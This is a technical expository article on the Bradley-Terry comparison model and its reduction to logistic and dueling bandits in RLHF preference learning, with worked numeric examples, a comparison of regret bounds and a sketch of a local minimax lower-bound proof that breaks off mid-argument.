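# Reducing preference learning to logistic bandits: the Bradley-Terry model, its sigmoid link and the limits of regret lower bounds

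## Pairwise comparisons, the sigmoid and bandit problems

Preference learning estimates how much people value things from the choices they make between them. In its best-known use with language models, a rater reads a prompt and a model's two responses to it, then marks the better one without scoring either. A developer uses many of these comparisons to estimate a hidden number for each response, called its latent reward, and then trains the model to write responses with high latent rewards.

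This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which the developer draws prompts at random from a pool, a fine-tuned starting model writes two responses to each, and a human labeller picks the one they prefer. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides the rest into two steps. The developer first fits a reward function to the recorded choices, then searches for a policy (a rule that picks responses to prompts) that has a high fitted reward and doesn't depart too far from the starting model. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the idea earlier, before its use in chatbots. People compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour,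 and their choices replaced the reward signal that the environment would normally supply.

### Why raters compare instead of scoring

The statistician Ralph Bradley came to paired comparisons through taste tests. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) explains that these comparisons suit cases with no natural measuring scale, and that tasters can judge taste or smell more easily when they have few samples to consider at a time. The helpfulness of a written answer also has no natural unit.

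Comparisons can give more accurate estimates than scores, even though a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two. Anyone can turn a pair of scores into a comparison by checking which is larger, but concluding from this that comparisons can never do better assumes that people make the same kind of error when they score as when they compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that experiments contradict this assumption. In the experiments of *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), which covered a variety of tasks, the noise per answer was often significantly higher in scores. Comparisons gave the more accurate estimates whenever their own noise was low enough, so the choice between the two methods depends on the task.

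Two studies of specific tasks favour comparisons over ratings. For computer-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.77 with pairwise judgments and 0.62 with a rating scale, and the pairwise method was about six seconds faster per page. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons of image captions faster and more consistent between raters. Agreement between raters is weaker evidence than accuracy, since raters can share a mistake. The advantage in effort does not seem to be general, since *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) lists higher effort as a drawback of comparisons. It also notes that the best items may all receive the maximum score, which makes them indistinguishable by score, and it recommends collecting both kinds of data. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*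 (2025), common practice in RLHF is to train on rankings.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, a developer needs an assumption about how the one depends on the other. Write x for the prompt (the context), a and a' for two responses (the actions), and r(x, a) for the latent reward of a. The Bradley-Terry model assumes

P(a beats a' | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a')), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

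The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any reward gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Each response has a 50% chance of being preferred when their rewards are equal, and the better response has an 88% chance when the gap is 2.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), which calculates the results of chess tournaments by maximising a probability, even when some pairs of players have met more often than others. He gave each player r a positive strength u_r and let r beat s with probability u_r/(u_r + u_s). If each player's reward is the logarithm of their strength, this ratio becomes the sigmoid formula. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates Zermelo's paper a year earlier, describes the field as mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Bradley and Milton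 Terry published the same model in 1952, perhaps without knowing of Zermelo's work. Elo chess ratings are also based on this model.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula from a principle about choice. Suppose a rater who sees three responses picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under Luce's choice axiom, removing the third response does not change the ratio between the other two probabilities, so the rater now picks the first with probability 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give a short proof that choices obey this axiom exactly when every item has a fixed strength and is chosen with probability proportional to it. With two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which some authors therefore call the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

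The sigmoid is still an assumption. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the normal distribution instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. Human answers can also depart from both models, which a later section covers.

In a taste test that Bradley reanalyses, tasters made 372 comparisons among four variants of one product, and variant 2 beat variant 1 in 112 of their 140 comparisons. The model's fitted strengths for variants 1 to 4, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. They imply an 83% chance that variant 2 beats variant 1, compared with the observed 80%. No taster compared variants 3 and 4, but the model still gives variant 3 a 62% chance of beating variant 4, because both were compared with variants 1 and 2. Bradley's test of fit gave no reason to doubt the model on these data, though it had only two degrees of freedom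 because one pair was missing.

Choices do not determine the rewards completely. Add the same constant c to every reward, and the gap becomes

(r(x, a) + c) − (r(x, a') + c) = r(x, a) − r(x, a').

Adding a constant c to every reward leaves all the win probabilities unchanged because c cancels, so no amount of comparison data can identify it. In Zermelo's terms, doubling all the strengths changes no probability, which is why he had to fix their sum before he could compute them. In RLHF the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as long as raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Only differences between latent rewards are therefore meaningful. A gap of 3, for example, puts the odds that the higher-reward response wins at e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1. Multiplying all rewards by 2 would change those odds, so the model fixes the unit of reward but not the zero point.

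### The slope of the sigmoid and the constant κ

The information a comparison gives about the size of a gap u depends on the slope of σ, σ̇(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is the rate at which the win probability changes as the gap grows.

| Reward gap u | Chance that the better response wins | Slope σ̇(u) | 1/σ̇(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 |
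| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Raising a gap from 0 to 1 lifts the better response's win probability from 50% to 73%, a difference that a few dozen comparisons would reveal. Raising it from 10 to 11 cuts the worse response's chance of winning from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 60,000. With either gap, the better response would most likely win all of a thousand comparisons, so we could not distinguish the two gaps from the data. Such a comparison is saturated, meaning that its outcome is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the gap.

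The last column is 1/σ̇(u) = e^u + 2 + e^(−u), which grows like e^u for large gaps. The constant κ is its largest value over all the comparisons that a problem allows. κ is about e^R, where R is the reward range, the largest gap between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Many papers instead bound each reward between −S and S, which allows gaps up to R = 2S. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the example S = 5, for which κ exceeds 22,000 (the bottom row of the table). Some papers use κ for the inverse of this quantity, so a reader has to convert their formulas before comparing them.

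κ describes the worst comparison available, so one absurd response in the pool can make κ enormous, even if the learner never shows that response to anyone. Whether κ belongs in a guarantee, and to what power, depends on which comparisons the learner makes and on its objective.

### Three bandit problems

In a bandit problem, a learner picks one option, called an arm, in each of T rounds and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. It sees only the reward of the arm it picked. For example, a news site faces a bandit problem when it chooses one of several headlines to show each visitor and counts the clicks.

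In a logistic bandit, each arm is a vector x of known features. The reward is 1 with probability σ(x·θ) and 0 otherwise, where θ is an unknown vector of weights. For example, an advertiser who wants as many clicks as possible might describe each advertisement by its length, colour and topic. All advertisements share the same weights, so a click on one gives information about others that the advertiser has not yet shown.

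In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. For example, a film service might show a user two suggestions and record which one the user chooses, but not how much the user enjoyed either film. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one action beats another is σ applied to the difference in their latent rewards. The learner still aims to choose actions with high latent rewards.

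### Regret and the suboptimality gap

Cumulative regret is the total reward a learner loses by not making the best choice in every round. For example, three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, might have rewards 0, 1 and 2. In an ordinary bandit, a learner that picks A, B, B and C in four rounds then has a cumulative regret of 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4.

Because each round has two responses, the definition of regret needs a convention. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the average shortfall of the two responses, and they call the sum over rounds the duel regret. Four duels might run as follows.

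| Duel | Average reward of the two | Shortfall from C |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A against C | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C against C | 2 | 0 |

The duel regret is 3. A more lenient measure, weak regret, counts only the shortfall of the better response in each pair, and is 1 here. Neither sum depends on which response wins each duel. The last duel adds no regret, but it also gives no information about the rewards, because the win probability for C against itself is 1/2 whatever the rewards are.

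The suboptimality gap, sometimes called simple regret, measures only the loss of the policy the learner outputs after the four rounds. If the final policy answers with C, the gap is 0. If it answers with B, the gap is 1, which could easily happen here because B wins a single duel against C with probability 27%. When there are many prompts, Das and colleagues define the gap as the final policy's largest loss on any prompt. The suboptimality gap is the natural measure for RLHF when hired raters compare the answers and the public uses only the finished model.

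### What a minimax lower bound claims

An upper bound on regret is a promise about one algorithm: on every problem in some class, its loss after T rounds stays below a stated amount. A minimax lower bound concerns all algorithms at once. It claims that for every algorithm the class contains at least one problem on which the expected loss reaches a stated amount L(T). In symbols,

min over algorithms of (max over problems of expected loss) ≥ L(T).

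The hard problem may differ from one algorithm to another, and an algorithm that happens to suit a particular problem can do far better on it than the bound. For instance, a learner that always duels C against C has zero regret in the example above, which is below the bound. But if the class also contains the problem in which A has reward 2 and C has reward 0, the same learner incurs a regret of 2 in every round of that problem.

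A lower bound therefore applies to a specific class of problems and a specific measure of loss. The bound still holds if problems are added to the class, because the worst case cannot get easier, but it may fail if problems are removed, because those may be the ones that made it true. A different measure of loss requires a new argument, even if the learner sees the same data.

When rewards are linear in known features, a Bradley-Terry duel between a and a' produces a 1 with the same probability as a logistic-bandit round whose arm is the difference between the two feature vectors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues write that dueling bandits under the Bradley-Terry model inherit the technical challenges of logistic bandits. Das and colleagues, by contrast, remark that their problem does not reduce to a standard logistic bandit, since a learner can only compare responses to the same prompt. The objectives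 also differ. A logistic-bandit learner tries to maximize the number of ones, while a dueling learner gains nothing when the response it listed first wins. The matching likelihoods therefore leave open whether the two problems have the same limits on regret.

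## Turning a comparison into a logistic observation

The two likelihoods match because, when rewards are linear, a comparison depends on the two responses only through the difference between their features. Suppose that a known function φ describes each response to a prompt by d numbers, its features, and that the latent reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x, a) = φ(x, a)·θ, with unknown weights θ. Das and colleagues suggest removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model and using the model's remaining output as φ. The reward gap is then

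r(x, a) − r(x, a') = z·θ, where z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, a').

Let y be 1 if the rater prefers a and 0 if the rater prefers a'. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y = 1 with probability σ(z·θ), which is also the probability of a 1 when the learner in a logistic bandit plays the arm z. Nobody could tell from the vectors and labels alone whether they came from raters or from clicks on advertisements. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, because swapping them turns z into −z and y into 1 − y, and the observed choice keeps its probability since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u).

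### Estimating the weights

The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ under which the recorded choices were most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the log-loss

L(θ) = −Σ [y log σ(z·θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z·θ))],

where the sum runs over all comparisons so far. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if θ gave the winner a 50% chance, and 4.6 if θ gave it only 1%. The loss is convex, so a standard optimiser can find the minimum without getting stuck elsewhere.

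The second derivatives of the loss form a d × d matrix, the Hessian:

H(θ) = Σ σ̇(z·θ) zzᵀ + λI.

The Hessian of the penalized loss, H = λI + Σ σ′(zᵀθ) zzᵀ, measures how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from the minimum in each direction. Here z is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses being compared. Each comparison adds its own matrix zzᵀ, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid at its reward gap zᵀθ, so a comparison with a large gap contributes almost nothing. The term λI comes from a small penalty on large weights. Without a penalty or a bound on θ, the estimate would diverge whenever the better response won every comparison.

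Suppose responses have two features, politeness and correctness. In ten comparisons, the responses differ only by one unit of politeness, so z = (1, 0), and the politer one wins six. In ten others, they differ only by one unit of correctness, so z = (0, 1), and the more correct one wins nine. With λ = 0, the fitted probabilities equal the observed 60% and 90%, so θ̂ = (ln 1.5, ln 9) ≈ (0.41, 2.20). The sigmoid's slopes at these probabilities are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the Hessian has 2.4 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Although both features had ten comparisons, the estimate of the politeness weight is more precise because the sigmoid is flatter at 90% than at 60%.

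The same weighting determines how much a new comparison would add. If one response is politer and the other is more correct, then z = (1, −1). The estimate gives the politer response a 1 in 7 chance of winning, and the slope is 0.12. If one response is both politer and more correct, then z = (1, 1). The estimate gives that response a 93% chance of winning, and the slope is 0.064. The first comparison would carry nearly twice the weight in the Hessian.

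### The confidence ellipsoid and self-concordance

A learner also needs to know which other weights the data still allow. The usual answer is an ellipsoid around the estimate, the set of all θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H(θ̂) (θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

In the example, the ellipsoid is the set of θ satisfying 2.4(θ₁ − 0.41)² + 0.9(θ₂ − 2.20)² ≤ β². With β² = 5.99, the textbook large-sample value for 95% confidence in two dimensions, the politeness weight can differ from its estimate by up to 1.6 and the correctness weight by up to 2.6. The ellipsoid also bounds the error in any estimated reward gap, since |z·(θ − θ̂)| is at most β√(zᵀH⁻¹z). For z = (1, −1), the estimated gap is −1.8, with a margin of error of 3.0.

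The textbook radius assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance and the confidence set is used once. A bandit learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers and uses the set in every round, so it needs a larger radius. In *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021) use a confidence set that, with a chosen probability, contains the true weights in all rounds at once. Its radius grows roughly like √(d log t) after t rounds. They assume arms of length at most 1, but z can have length up to 2 when φ has length at most 1. Halving z and doubling θ leaves z·θ unchanged, so their result applies to comparisons if the bound on θ is doubled.

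One difficulty remains. The slopes inside H depend on θ, and the learner can only evaluate them at its estimate. If the sigmoid's slope could change abruptly between the estimate and the truth, the computed ellipsoid might be far too small. The sigmoid rules this out through a property called self-concordance:

|σ̈(u)| ≤ σ̇(u).

The proof takes one line. Differentiating σ̇ = σ(1 − σ) gives σ̈ = σ̇(1 − 2σ), and 1 − 2σ lies between −1 and 1. The logarithm of the slope therefore changes at a rate of at most 1, which means that

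σ̇(u) ≥ σ̇(v) e^(−|u − v|).

For instance, if the true weight of correctness were 1 instead of 2.20, the slope would be 0.197 instead of 0.09. This is 2.2 times as large, within the permitted factor of e^1.2 = 3.3.

An exponential factor would still be large when the estimate is far from the true value. Das and colleagues avoid it because their proof needs only a weighted integral of the slope along the line from the true gap to the estimated one, which they show falls with the square of the distance between the two gaps, not exponentially. Their radius therefore grows like S^(3/2), where S bounds the length of θ, and does not contain κ.

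The cruder alternative is to replace every slope with the smallest one the problem allows, 1/κ. If the example came from a problem with gaps of up to 10, κ would be about 22,000, and each direction would count for 10/22,000 instead of 2.4 or 0.9. With the same data and the same β, the confidence ellipse would then extend about 115 either way, which is too wide to be useful.

### Reusing the logistic estimators

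Everything up to this point depends only on the likelihood, so it carries over from logistic bandits to comparisons. Linearity is not essential. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, extend the reduction to rewards described by a kernel k, a function that measures the similarity of two actions. They measure the similarity of two comparisons, (a, a') and (b, b'), by

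k(a, b) + k(a', b') − k(a, b') − k(a', b).

When k is the dot product of feature vectors, the new kernel is the dot product of the two difference vectors. The loss for comparisons then equals the ordinary logistic loss with the new kernel in place of k. Ben Yahmed and colleagues build log-loss confidence sets from the differences r(a) − r(a') for a general class of reward functions.

The maximum likelihood estimate has no closed formula, so a learner that refits after every answer has to store all T comparisons and go through them again each time. This takes on the order of T² log T computation in total. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) borrows an estimator from logistic bandits that uses each comparison once and then discards it, keeping only the current estimate and a running version of H.

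1. Compute the prediction error e = σ(z·θ) − y.
2. Add η σ̇(z·θ) zzᵀ to H, where η is a step size, and call the result H̃.
3. Move the estimate by −η H̃⁻¹ez, and bring it back into the allowed set if it has left it.
4. Add σ̇(z·θ) zzᵀ to H, with the slope taken at the new estimate.

Suppose the politer response in the example wins the comparison z = (1, −1), despite odds of 6 to 1 against it. With η = 1, the estimate moves from (0.41, 2.20) to (0.71, 1.39). The weight on correctness changes more because it was less certain. Refitting to all 21 comparisons gives (0.71, 1.58), so the single step comes close with much less computation.

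Li and colleagues prove that their confidence set has a radius of order √d, up to logarithms, when they measure distance with the running H. If they use the unweighted matrix Σ zzᵀ instead, the error is of order √(κd), compared with κ√d in earlier analyses of maximum likelihood. Das and colleagues also keep κ out of the radius with a full refit, so the one-pass update is not the only way to get this improvement. The one-pass update also keeps total computation proportional to T and uses memory that does not grow with T.

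Li and colleagues fitted a reward model on 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Their one-pass algorithm picked 6,400 comparisons from a public preference dataset. After 1,489 seconds of training, the fitted reward ranked 70.4% of held-out pairs correctly. A method that refitted by maximum likelihood and also picked its comparisons reached 69.8% in 4,982 seconds. The accuracies varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points over five runs, so the 0.6-point lead is weak evidence of better accuracy, and with randomly picked comparisons the one-pass method was slightly behind (69.0% against 69.5%). The threefold difference in training time is much clearer. For speed, the implementation approximates the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix without forming it, so the experiment tested a close variant of the algorithm in the proofs.

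### Why a win is not a reward

In a duel the label is only evidence about which response is better, whereas in a logistic bandit the label is the reward. Abeille and colleagues therefore define regret in a logistic bandit as the difference between the best arm's probability of a 1 and the chosen arm's, summed over the rounds.

A developer who overlooks this might treat every ordered pair of responses as an arm and count a win for the first response as the arm's reward. Responses A, B and C from the previous section have latent rewards 0, 1 and 2.

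| First response against second | Chance of a 1 | Logistic regret per round | Duel regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against A | 88% | 0 | 1 |
| C against B | 73% | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| B against A | 73% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| C against C | 50% | 0.38 | 0 |

A good logistic-bandit algorithm would learn to play C, the best response, against A, the worst, in nearly every round. This pair has the largest gap and so the highest chance of a 1, but it incurs a duel regret of 1 each time. C against C has no duel regret, yet it looks like the worst arm in the table. When the reward range is wide, the algorithm would also use nearly all its comparisons on the most saturated pair available.

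Changing the regret assigned to each vector z would not fix this, because the probability of a 1 depends on the difference between two rewards, while duel regret depends on their sum. If the only feature of a response is its reward, then C against B and B against A both give the vector z = 1, but one has three times the duel regret of the other. A dueling learner therefore has to keep track of which two responses produced each vector.

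In a duel, the learner also has to give up some reward to learn. In an ordinary logistic bandit, playing the best arm normally keeps giving the learner information about θ. Pairing the best response with itself in a duel gives z = 0 and leaves the Hessian unchanged, so the learner gains no information about θ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues build this trade-off into their algorithm, which picks the pair of responses that maximises r̂(a) + r̂(a') + ω(a, a'). Here r̂ is the estimated reward, and ω is the most that any two reward functions still in the confidence set disagree about the reward gap between a and a'. The r̂ terms favour good responses, and ω, which is zero for two identical responses, favours pairs that the learner can still learn from.

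### Does it matter that comparisons stay within one prompt?

The restriction to one prompt, which Das and colleagues gave as their reason against a reduction, rules out some vectors. The available ones form the set

Z = {φ(x, a) − φ(x, a') : x any prompt, a and a' any responses to it}.

But a logistic bandit can restrict which vectors are available. Abeille and colleagues allow any finite or infinite set of arms of bounded length, which includes Z. In the setting of Das and colleagues, the learner chooses both the prompt and the responses, so it can pick any member of Z in any round. The labels follow the logistic law exactly. If users supplied the prompts instead, only part of Z would be available in each round, but the likelihood of each label would have the same form.

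Comparing only responses to the same prompt also loses no information needed to choose the final policy. The policy's loss on a prompt is the reward gap between the best response and the one it gives, and the vector for this gap is in Z. Z has no vector for the gap between an answer to a cookery question and an answer to a legal question, but a policy doesn't have to choose between them. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels from every z, but its weight doesn't affect the choice of response.

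The objectives do not match. Das and colleagues measure success by the suboptimality gap in latent reward, whereas a standard logistic bandit counts the rewards of 1 lost during learning. This mismatch would remain with only one prompt, where the learner could compare every response with every other. Their conclusion is therefore right for the whole problem, but the restriction to one prompt does not explain it. A later remark in the same paper, that work on logistic bandits measures rewards after applying the sigmoid, comes closer to an explanation. The observations do reduce to those of a logistic bandit, and the paper relies on this when it takes its confidence set from the logistic-bandit literature.

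Z contains −z whenever it contains z, and it always contains 0. A logistic bandit in which every arm has a better than even chance of returning 1 therefore cannot arise from comparisons. A lower bound that relies on such bandits would need a new proof for comparisons.

### Letting a bandit algorithm choose one side

The naive reduction fails because the algorithm can choose a weak opponent for itself. Fixing the opponent prevents this. Pásztor and colleagues begin by fixing the second action and giving it a reward of 0. The first action then wins with probability σ(r(a)), and the problem is a logistic bandit whose best arm is the best action. But a fixed opponent keeps adding regret. If B were the fixed opponent in the table above, a learner would settle on C and incur a regret of 0.5 in every duel.

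Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, let the opponent improve. They keep the two choices separate instead of merging them into one vector, and hand at least one of them to an algorithm for ordinary bandits. Their method Doubler divides time into epochs that double in length, with 2, 4, 8 duels and so on. In each epoch, the bandit algorithm chooses the second action and receives a reward of 1 if that action wins. Doubler draws the first action, the opponent, at random from those the algorithm played in the previous epoch.

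The analysis of Doubler puts rewards between 0 and 1 and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, so that an action with reward v beats one with reward u with probability (1 + v − u)/2. If the opponents in an epoch have average reward m, the action wins with probability (1 + v − m)/2. Since m is constant within the epoch, maximising wins is the same as maximising reward, and reducing the reward by 0.1 lowers the probability of winning by 0.05. As the bandit algorithm improves, its opponents in the next epoch improve too, and both sides approach the best action. If the bandit algorithm's regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, Doubler's regret is at most a constant times that regret. If it grows only like a power of log T, the bound for Doubler has an extra factor of log T.

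A second method, MultiSBM, runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible first action and avoids the extra logarithm when the number of actions is finite. A third, Sparring, gives each side of the comparison its own bandit algorithm and rewards the winner. Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for Sparring, because each algorithm's opponent keeps changing, but it had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated scenarios, five of which used the sigmoid.

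The proofs for Doubler and MultiSBM rely on a linear link, although the paper has preliminary results for other links. With the sigmoid, the best action still wins most often against any fixed mix of opponents, but the ratio of the difference in win rate to the difference in reward depends on the opponent. An action whose reward is 1 below the best wins 27% of duels against the best action, 23 percentage points fewer than the best action would. Against an opponent 10 below the best, the difference is less than 0.01 percentage points. A proof that allowed for the worst ratio would bring κ back into the regret bound. By contrast, the feature-difference reduction treats the sigmoid exactly but does not supply the right objective.

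Ailon and colleagues also note the reverse construction, in which a dueling algorithm solves an ordinary bandit problem. One way is to pull both of the actions it proposes, observe their rewards u and v, and toss a coin with probability (1 + v − u)/2 to produce the answer the algorithm expects. Each duel uses two pulls, so the bandit regret is at most twice the duel regret. Up to this factor, the lower bounds for ordinary bandits therefore apply to duels with the straight-line link.

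## The regret lower bound for logistic bandits and how it is proved

When the link is the sigmoid instead of a straight line, the known lower bound comes from logistic bandits. Under this bound, the flatter the sigmoid is at the best arm, the less regret a learner must incur. The early upper bounds instead grew as the sigmoid became flatter, and researchers took about a decade to correct them.

### The upper bounds from 2010 to 2021

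In a logistic bandit, playing x instead of the best arm x* adds σ(x*·θ) − σ(x·θ) to the learner's regret. Filippi and colleagues proved the first regret bound for this problem in *Parametric Bandits* (2010). Their bound grows like κd√T, where κ is a worst-case constant. In *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020), Faury, Abeille and colleagues give the example of online advertising, where a click probability of 1 in 1,000 makes κ about 1,000.

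The table below compares this bound with its successors on one problem. The arms are all the vectors of length at most 1 in d = 10 dimensions, θ has length 5, and the learner plays T = 1.5 million rounds. The best arm returns a 1 with probability 99.3%, and κ is about 150. The figures omit constants, logarithms and powers of the length of θ.

| Work | Regret bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
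| Filippi and colleagues (2010) | κd√T | 1,800,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, first algorithm | √κ · d√T | 150,000 |
| Faury and colleagues, second algorithm | d√T + κd² | 27,000 |
| Abeille and colleagues | d√(T/κ*) + d³ | 2,000 |

The 2010 bound is vacuous here, because regret over 1.5 million rounds cannot exceed 1.5 million. The bound is weak because it assumes that every observation is as uninformative as one from the flattest part of the sigmoid, where the slope is 1/κ, and that every mistake adds as much regret as one on the steepest part, where the slope is 1/4, although no arm has both properties.

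Filippi and colleagues had conjectured that √κ could replace κ, and the first algorithm of Faury and colleagues confirmed this. Their second algorithm bounds the error in an arm's predicted probability by two terms. The first depends on the slope at that arm and shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, so it adds up to about √T. The second contains κ but shrinks like 1/t, so it adds up to only a power of log T. After enough rounds, κ has almost no influence on the total.

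Abeille and colleagues then showed that flatness can reduce the main term. Their bound contains κ*, the value of 1/σ̇ at the best arm only. In the example, κ* equals κ because the best arm is one of the two flattest points, but in general κ* can be much smaller.

### Why a flat sigmoid near the best arm reduces regret

A flatter sigmoid near the best arm makes learning harder but reduces the regret from each mistake, and the second effect is larger. Suppose a learner plays arms close to the best one for T rounds. Each observation carries information in proportion to the slope 1/κ*, so the learner's estimate of an arm's log-odds x·θ has an error of about √(κ*/T). The regret from choosing the wrong arm because of this error is the error times the slope, or 1/√(κ*T) per round, which adds up to √(T/κ*) over T rounds.

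For instance, κ* is 150 when the best arm returns a 1 with probability 99.3%, and 4 when it does so half the time. The error in the log-odds is about six times larger in the first case, but an error of a given size adds about 38 times less regret, so the total regret is about six times smaller.

This helps only if the slope is small at the best arm. If the best advertisement gets a click half the time and the others almost never do, κ is large but κ* is 4, so the main term is still of order d√T. If the best advertisement gets only one click per 1,000 views, κ* is about 1,000. A small regret is then unsurprising, because a learner that never got a click would lose only T/1,000 clicks.

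### The long-term and transitory regimes

The algorithm of Abeille and colleagues, OFULog, keeps a confidence set for θ. In each round it looks for the arm and the plausible θ that together give the highest probability of a 1, and plays that arm. Its regret has two parts:

regret ≲ d√(T/κ*) + min(κd², d² + N),

where N is the number of rounds in which it plays what the paper calls a detrimental arm. (The paper replaces κ in this formula by its value for the true θ alone, which is never larger.) The first part dominates in the long run, which the paper calls the permanent regime. The second part is the regret of a transitory regime, before the learner has discarded the detrimental arms.

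The long-term part depends on the slopes of the arms the learner actually plays, because its proof gives a bound of d√(Σ σ̇(x·θ)), with the sum over all rounds. Self-concordance then gives

σ̇(x·θ) − σ̇(x*·θ) ≤ σ(x*·θ) − σ(x·θ).

The right-hand side is the regret of playing x. The sum of the slopes can therefore exceed T/κ* by at most the total regret. A learner with low regret must then, in most rounds, play arms where the sigmoid is about as flat as it is at the best arm.

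Detrimental arms lie far down the left tail of the sigmoid. If the best arm, x*, returns a 1 more than half the time, they are the arms with log-odds of −1 or less, which return a 1 at most 27% of the time. If x* returns a 1 less than half the time, they are the arms where the sigmoid's slope is at most half its slope at x*. In both cases they incur much more regret than a near-optimal arm, and their almost constant zeros provide little information about θ.

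A learner can still rule out any single detrimental arm quickly. OFULog plays an arm only while the data leave open that it matches the best one, and a run of zeros soon rules this out. If the best arm has log-odds of at least −1, Abeille and colleagues show that OFULog plays each detrimental arm at most about d log T times. If the best arm's success probability p is lower than that, the limit on the number of plays is larger by a factor of 1/p, but each play then loses at most p. In both cases, K detrimental arms contribute about dK to the regret. This bound is useless with infinitely many arms, but when the arms fill the unit ball, the proof can use geometry to divide the detrimental rounds into at most d + 1 groups of about d² rounds each, which gives d³. The theorem for the ball states d² for this term, but the proof supports only d³.

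### What the lower bound states

Abeille and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the long-term rate. The arms in this theorem are all the vectors of length exactly 1, which form the unit sphere in d dimensions. Take any parameter θ₀, write κ* for its value of 1/σ̇ at the best arm, and let T be at least d²κ*. Then there is a small distance ε_T such that

min over algorithms of (max over θ with ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε_T of expected regret) ≥ c · d√(T/κ*).

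The factor c does not depend on d or T, but the proof shows that it shrinks as θ₀ gets longer.

The bound is called local because the maximum runs only over parameters close to θ₀. In an ordinary minimax bound, the hard problem could be any problem, including one whose best arm succeeds half the time, and the bound would then give no information about problems with a flat optimum. Here the hard problem must resemble θ₀, and its κ* must lie between 5/6 and 6/5 of the value at θ₀. The maximum cannot be restricted to θ₀ alone, since an algorithm that always plays the best arm for θ₀ has no regret there.

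Since the theorem holds around every θ₀, it also has a global version. For any algorithm and any T, d and κ* with T ≥ d²κ*, there is a problem with exactly that κ* on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order d√(T/κ*).

### The trade-off behind the bound

On the sphere, the best arm points in the same direction as θ. In the ten-dimensional example, let θ₀ = (5, 0, …, 0), so that the best arm is (1, 0, …, 0). Suppose instead that the true parameter is one of the 512 vectors (5, ±0.1, …, ±0.1), with the nine signs unknown. The best arm for each vector has small components in the last nine coordinates, with the same signs as the parameter. A learner that plays only (1, 0, …, 0) cannot learn these signs, because this arm has the same log-odds under all 512 parameters.

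The learner does better to ignore the signs, which adds about 90 to its regret over 1.5 million rounds. To learn a sign, it could play the arm that points in that direction, which returns a 1 with probability 52.5% or 47.5%, depending on the sign. After 400 plays it would identify the sign correctly about 84% of the time. But each play adds about 0.49 to the regret, so testing all nine directions this way would add about 1,800.

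If the nine coordinates were ±0.21 instead, ignoring their signs would add about 400 to the regret, and so would testing them to the same reliability. With larger coordinates, testing the signs adds less regret than ignoring them. The hardest problems for the learner therefore have coordinates near ±0.21, where both strategies lead to high regret, and the proof shows that no other strategy can achieve regret of a lower order.

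### The proof in steps

The alternatives are θ = (‖θ₀‖, ±ε, …, ±ε), with ε² = c₁√(κ*/T) for a small constant c₁. They all have the same length and therefore the same κ*, which differs slightly from the κ* of θ₀. Their squared distance from θ₀ is (d − 1)ε², or about d√(κ*/T), and the condition T ≥ d²κ* keeps it small. The sketch in the paper's main text gives √(κ*/T) without the factor d, which appears only in the appendix, from the sum over the d − 1 directions.

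**Low regret keeps the learner near the best arm.** For two vectors on the sphere, the difference in log-odds is x*·θ − x·θ = ½‖θ‖ ‖x − x*‖². The sigmoid's slope between these two values is at least 1/κ*, because the best arm has the flattest position on the sphere. A round therefore costs at least

(‖θ‖ / 2κ*) ‖x − x*‖².

The proof now assumes that the learner's regret is at most d√(T/κ*) under every alternative, because if the regret were larger under any of them, the lower bound would already hold.

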